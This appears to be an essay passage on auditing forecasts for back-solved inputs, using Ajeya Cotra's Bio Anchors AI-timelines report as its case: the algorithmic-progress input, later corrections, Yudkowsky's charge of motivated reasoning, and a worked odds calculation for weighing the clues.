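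Cotra estimated the requirement by comparison with biology. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had put the human brain's computing power at about 10^15 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Cotra assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times that to run, then worked out how much computation it would take to train a model of that size. The result depends heavily on how long each training task lasts, which could be anywhere from a second to several years, so she made three estimates for different task lengths. She added three comparisons: the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, a network with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes, and the computation of every animal brain in evolutionary history.

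Cotra posted the report online as *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), and Rohin Shah summarised it in a comment on the post. The table gives her weight for each comparison, or "anchor", and her central estimates.

| Anchor | Weight | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Time for better algorithms to halve that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain over 32 years | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 20% | 10^31 | 3 years |
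| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 15% | 10^38 | 2 years |
| All of evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years |
| More than any of these | 10% | | |

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 floating-point operations to train. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that and the price of computation halving every two and a half. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and she considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible. According to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), she put the chance at 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

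The strange anchors attracted the most ridicule but had little effect on the median. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the median date.

### The input that went wrong

Alexander blames the input in the last column of the table. Cotra took it mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019. The 2019 program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, the 2012 program, to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years for two reasons. Researchers had been working directly on that image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model. Such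 a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision and language.

The reasoning was sensible, but according to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where many improvements remain, than on easy ones like AlexNet's. He cites later figures from Epoch AI in which the computation used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms become 3.0 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. By his account, Cotra had assumed total growth of 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing only about 1.3-fold.

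A rough calculation separates the effect of Cotra's judgement on the date from the effect of her source. It assumes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and constant growth, so it leaves out the real model's ranges and upper limits.

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Effective compute grows each year by | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, about 1.3x | 3.6x | 22 |
| The image study's own, 1.7x | 4.7x | 18 |
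| Epoch's, 3.0x | 8.3x | 13 |
| Epoch's, with its figure for computation too | 10.7x | 12 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for nearly all of the ten-year difference. Lengthening the halving time accounts for about four years, and relying on the image study accounts for about five more.

### How firm the correction is

The corrected figure of 10.7 is less certain than its precision suggests. Alexander's single 3.6 for Cotra is some kind of average, because her growth rate wasn't constant. Under her assumptions, effective compute would grow at least 4.5-fold a year before 2025, while spending climbed from a few million dollars to $1 billion, and about 2.5-fold a year after that, with spending doubling every two years.

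The 3.0 is an estimate from published models, not from an experiment. It is too low if the developers with the best algorithms also do the largest training runs, and too high if those developers economise on computation. A fairly large error would not remove the correction, since progress of 2x a year would still give 16 years in the calculation above, compared with Cotra's 22.

The date that usually accompanies the correction is shakier. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Bio Anchors that lets AI speed up its own development. Alexander gives its median as 2043, and John Crox, who reran it in 2025, gives about 2040 for full automation of the economy. Crox's rerun came out at about 2030, and Alexander presents this as the result of putting in Epoch's numbers. But Crox made two changes:

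| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then allowed for spending to slow down and reported a range of scenarios from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

His second change cut the computation needed for full automation 5,000-fold. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks and extrapolated from there. He calls this the more debatable change and says the percentage is hard to ground in data. About half of the move to 2030 therefore comes from a judgement, made when many people in AI had just started to expect full automation within a few years. Alexander remarks that 2030 "matches the current vibes". That match is a poor test of the corrected forecast, because the complaint about the original is that it matched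 the vibes of 2020.

### Four explanations for one number

When an input largely determines the result but has weak support, there are at least four possible explanations. Each implies something different about the record, so the reviewer can write down what she would expect to find under each one before she checks it.

| Explanation | What she should find if it is right | What the record on algorithmic progress contains |
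|---|---|---|
| Evidence available then | Others using the same sources would get about the same value | The main study gave 16 months, far slower than Epoch's later rate |
| Honest error | A slip or bad inference that the author had no reason to want | Cotra expected an easy benchmark to overstate progress, and it understated it |
| Disclosed judgement | An adjustment with its size, reasons and doubts stated | She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that many readers would want to change it |
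| Back-solving | The value, or the inputs around it, moved to protect a result | No published draft or testimony of this kind |

These explanations can all be partly true of one number. The 16-month figure was the available evidence, lengthening it to 2 to 3.5 years was a disclosed judgement, and the belief behind that judgement was wrong. Asking whether the number as a whole was honest or back-solved would hide these differences.

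Disclosure matters a lot in deciding whether a value was back-solved. Cotra said that she had spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" of the model's four main parts, and she posted the draft with a warning that its estimates were still changing. Disclosure doesn't settle the question, because a person can disclose an adjustment and still have made it for a reason she didn't notice. A critic who blogs as nostalgebraist approved of Cotra's openness and objected instead that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

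The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in because it is a claim about what the author would have done if the evidence had been different. In the Mississippi lock study, memos and testimony showed that an officer changed a value after seeing results. There is no similar evidence for Bio Anchors, so the argument has to rely on indirect evidence.

### The charge

Yudkowsky first attacked Cotra's report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988 with Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose book of that year projected human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky put Cotra's report in the same line of failed forecasts. He also cited "Platt's law", a joke that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's had. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that most of the critique concerned assumptions the report did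 not make. He valued the model mainly for setting bounds on the date.

In late 2025 Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy had let long timelines and low estimates of risk guide its funding, and had reached both through invalid reasoning. His main examples were Cotra's report for timelines and Carlsmith's 5% estimate for risk. He blamed the foundation more than Cotra, because it had chosen who would form an opinion and then rewarded the opinion they formed.

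A funder can bias a published estimate through its choice of analyst, even if the analyst didn't bend her inputs. Suppose a funder interviews five analysts whose honest estimates are 2030, 2035, 2045, 2050 and 2070, and hires the one who says 2050. Her report contains no back-solved input, and she can defend every number in it. Readers still learn less from it than they think, because the funder picked the estimate it preferred. An audit of the report can't detect this selection. The reviewer would need to know who else the funder considered and what happened to reports that reached other conclusions.

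People who had worked at or near Open Philanthropy disputed Yudkowsky's description. One wrote that the foundation had aimed most of its AI safety funding at shorter timelines and higher risks than he described. Another recalled that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did. Someone else shared the results of a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight staff members gave median dates from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Yudkowsky recalled that the foundation's leaders who disagreed with 2050 mostly favored a later date.

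If Cotra's colleagues expected AI in the 2030s, wanting to agree with them would have pulled her estimate earlier than 2050, while wanting to agree with sceptical academics would have pulled it later. She told Filan that the foundation already suspected at least a 10% chance by 2036 and wanted to know whether there was a good case for it, partly to persuade others. That was a motive to give early dates more probability, and the report gave 10% by 2031, but its forecast erred by being too late. Motives like these could explain an estimate of 2035, 2050 or 2070 equally well, so they are very weak evidence about any of them.

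### The reader's argument and Alexander's answer

A reader commenting under Alexander's 2026 post made the most careful version of the charge. The reader suggested that social pressure might have more or less settled the conclusion in advance, in which case a correct figure for algorithmic progress would only have led Cotra to adjust other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. The reader meant the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not deceit, and did not claim to know whether it had happened.

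The reader's evidence was that Cotra and Carlsmith both later revised their estimates in the direction general opinion had moved. Cotra attributed most of her 2022 revision to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" and little of it to events. The reader granted that both revisions came before ChatGPT's release, which caused the biggest shift in opinion.

Alexander replied that he had considered this, but looking into the details had made him believe it less. He said Cotra had used the only usable study of the speed of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose another value. She had admitted rounding the value towards slower progress, but even rounding it the other way would have left the date far too late. He added that one can always suspect anybody of having started from the conclusion.

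The calculation above supports him on the numbers. In the fastest long-run trend that Cotra cited, for a type of optimisation software, the requirement halved every 13 months. That rate would have given about 17 years, well above the 13 years from Epoch's rate. But she had somewhat more freedom than he allows. A commenter under Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that the same study found faster progress for some Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Anyone who wanted an earlier date could have cited those results and argued that they were closer to the systems in question.

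The reader's rejoinder was that the 2022 revision had shortened the timeline through about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. So other reasonable versions of the model had been available all along. The revision supports this:

- Cotra lowered the bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a system that could do nearly all remote work, especially science, and now thought that automating most AI research would be enough.
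- She gave more weight to training on short tasks, which needs far less computation.
- She added an explicit anchor for scaled-up versions of language models like GPT-3.

Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to 2040. None of the changes on this list required a new measurement, and she could have made at least the first one in 2020. Another commenter asked whether she still assumed a halving time of two and a half years when newer data suggested about one year.

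Alexander and the reader were partly answering different questions. Alexander defended the value of one input, while the reader was asking about the median. Alexander seems right about the input, since the record contains ordinary reasons for its value and no sign that it was chosen to produce the date. If Cotra could have reached 2040, her model left room to steer the median. But every forecast with uncertain inputs leaves that room, so this doesn't show that she steered it.

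The revision is also consistent with both explanations. If Cotra had been protecting the 2050 estimate, it would be odd for her to volunteer a date ten years earlier, unless the acceptable date had also moved. If she had kept 2050 despite her colleagues' arguments, a critic could have called that protection too. The reader admitted that the social-pressure hypothesis is worryingly hard to falsify.

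### Kokotajlo's 2030

Kokotajlo used the same spreadsheet at about the same time. He recalls setting each parameter to the value he thought right and getting a median of about 2030. Shah, who mostly liked Cotra's inputs, got about 2055. So three informed people used one model and got dates spanning 25 years, and each could defend their inputs.

In the 2025 discussion, Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo: if the method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, why not admit that the intuition comes first and the forecaster then looks for parameters to fit it? Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think his intuitions had come first, and that playing with the model had shifted them. But he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and said he embraced this. He described his models as tools for articulating, refining and sometimes changing intuitions that "still play a central role", and promised to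 say so more loudly in future releases.

Openly using a model to express an intuition isn't back-solving, but readers still have to judge how good the intuition is. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2030 has held up much better than the Bio Anchors forecast of 2050, which is some evidence for his judgement but almost none for the spreadsheet.

### Weighing the clues in odds

A reviewer who wants a probability can multiply odds, using the likelihood ratios from the start of the audit:

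odds after the clues = odds before × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2

Suppose a reader thinks that authors back-solve one in five decisive, weakly supported inputs. Her starting odds that this value was back-solved are 1 to 4. She then finds a draft in which a second input changed with no new evidence, and judges this three times as likely if the author was protecting the result as if not. She also learns that the author had seen the output before settling the value, which she judges twice as likely if the author was protecting the result. The odds become 1 × 3 × 2 to 4, or 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

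Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent both when she assumes back-solving and when she assumes its absence. The second clue's ratio should measure how much more likely that clue is with back-solving than without it, given that the first has already turned up. If the second clue is a colleague's memory of the same change that the draft records, its ratio is close to 1, and the odds are about 3 to 4, or 43%. If she counts four descriptions of a single clue with a ratio of 2 as separate clues, she gets 16 to 4, or 80%, instead of the correct 2 to 4, or 33%.

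Cotra and Carlsmith worked at the same foundation and talked to many of the same people, so whatever moved one's estimate, whether pressure or good arguments, probably moved the other's too. Their revisions are therefore weaker evidence than two independent revisions would be.

Here is one way to score the published clues as evidence for or against the hypothesis that Cotra's median would have come out near 2050 regardless of the evidence on the inputs. The percentages are rough judgements.

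| Clue | Chance if she steered | Chance if she didn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| She adjusted her main source towards slower progress | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| She later revised in the direction opinion had moved | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| She flagged the input as her least researched and invited changes | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Several people close to the foundation expected AI sooner than she did | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |

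The ratios multiply to 0.8, so odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 5, and the published evidence lowers the reviewer's probability only from 20% to 17%. To pass even odds, she would need ratios that multiply to more than 4, and none of these clues has a ratio near that.

A reviewer can also back-solve this calculation, because its inputs are subjective. A reviewer who scores the first two clues at 3 and 2 and forgets the other two gets 60%. She should publish the prior, each ratio and the clues that pointed the other way, so that readers can substitute their own values.

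### The auditor's own bias

To a reviewer in 2026, 2050 looks far too late, so every choice that delayed the date looks like a sign of back-solving. In 2020, many people would have found 2030 the suspicious answer. The reviewer can check whether hindsight is biasing her by imagining the opposite adjustment. Suppose Cotra had shortened the 16 months to 8, explained that frontier systems improve faster than image classifiers, admitted that she had spent little time on the question, and published a date of 2035. If the reviewer would call that a disclosed judgement, she has to call the real adjustment one too.

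People also rarely audit forecasts that came true, although a correct date can rest on errors that cancel out. A reviewer can learn how many faults an ordinary model contains by applying the same checklist to a forecast she agrees with. She can also ask someone else to rate the evidence for an input without showing them the forecast date. This keeps the date from biasing the rating if the rater doesn't know, for example, that a longer halving time means a later date.

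People who check an argument for back-solving have interests too. Yudkowsky had argued for shorter timelines for years, and he says Open Philanthropy's staff told him that reports like Cotra's would influence whether it funded his institute, MIRI. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, whose forecasts derive partly from Bio Anchors, so a verdict that the method was sound and one input was wrong suits him. The same tests apply to both men's arguments as to Cotra's.

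The most common mistake in such disputes is to treat an author's motive as a refutation of her conclusion. As with the toy forecast, proof that Cotra had aimed for 2050 would remove her model's support for that date, but the date could still be right. Yudkowsky argues that biological estimates provide very little information about arrival times, and argues separately, from his own view of AI, that Cotra's dates are too late. It is also a mistake to treat an author's good faith as a defence of her number. Cotra's openness about algorithmic progress did not make her figure of 1.3x a year any more accurate.

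### Wording the finding

A reviewer should claim only what they could show to a hostile reader. For Bio Anchors, the possible claims range from easily defended to indefensible.

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| "The median depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress." | Anyone can check it by rerunning the model |
| "That rate rests mainly on one study of image classifiers, which Cotra adjusted towards slower progress." | Her own text |
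| "Later estimates put the rate much higher." | Epoch's figures, with their uncertainty |
| "The model left enough freedom to produce dates from about 2030 to 2055." | Kokotajlo's and Shah's results |
| "Social pressure may have influenced the median." | Possible, but the same sentence fits almost any forecast |
| "Cotra chose her inputs to reach 2050." | No published evidence |

The fifth statement causes most of the trouble. It is true but conveys almost no information, and many readers will remember it as the sixth. Words such as "convenient", "suspiciously" and "happens to" also hint at steering without committing the writer to anything. A reviewer who thinks steering is likely should say how likely and give the clues; otherwise, she should leave the insinuation out.

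It also helps to make the number the subject of the finding and to say what would change it. A fair version for Bio Anchors might read:

The 2050 median depends strongly on how fast algorithms improve. Cotra set that rate below the figure in her main source, explained why, and said she had researched it little. Later estimates of the rate are much higher, and using them moves the median about a decade earlier. Published records don't show whether the date she expected influenced this or any other input, but dated drafts of the spreadsheet could.

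Before publishing, the reviewer should send the finding to the author and ask for the missing record. The author may have an early draft or a simple explanation, and either would be more useful than another indirect clue. titotal could apologise for overlooking a table in the *AI 2027* forecast, but an accusation about someone's motives is much harder to retract.
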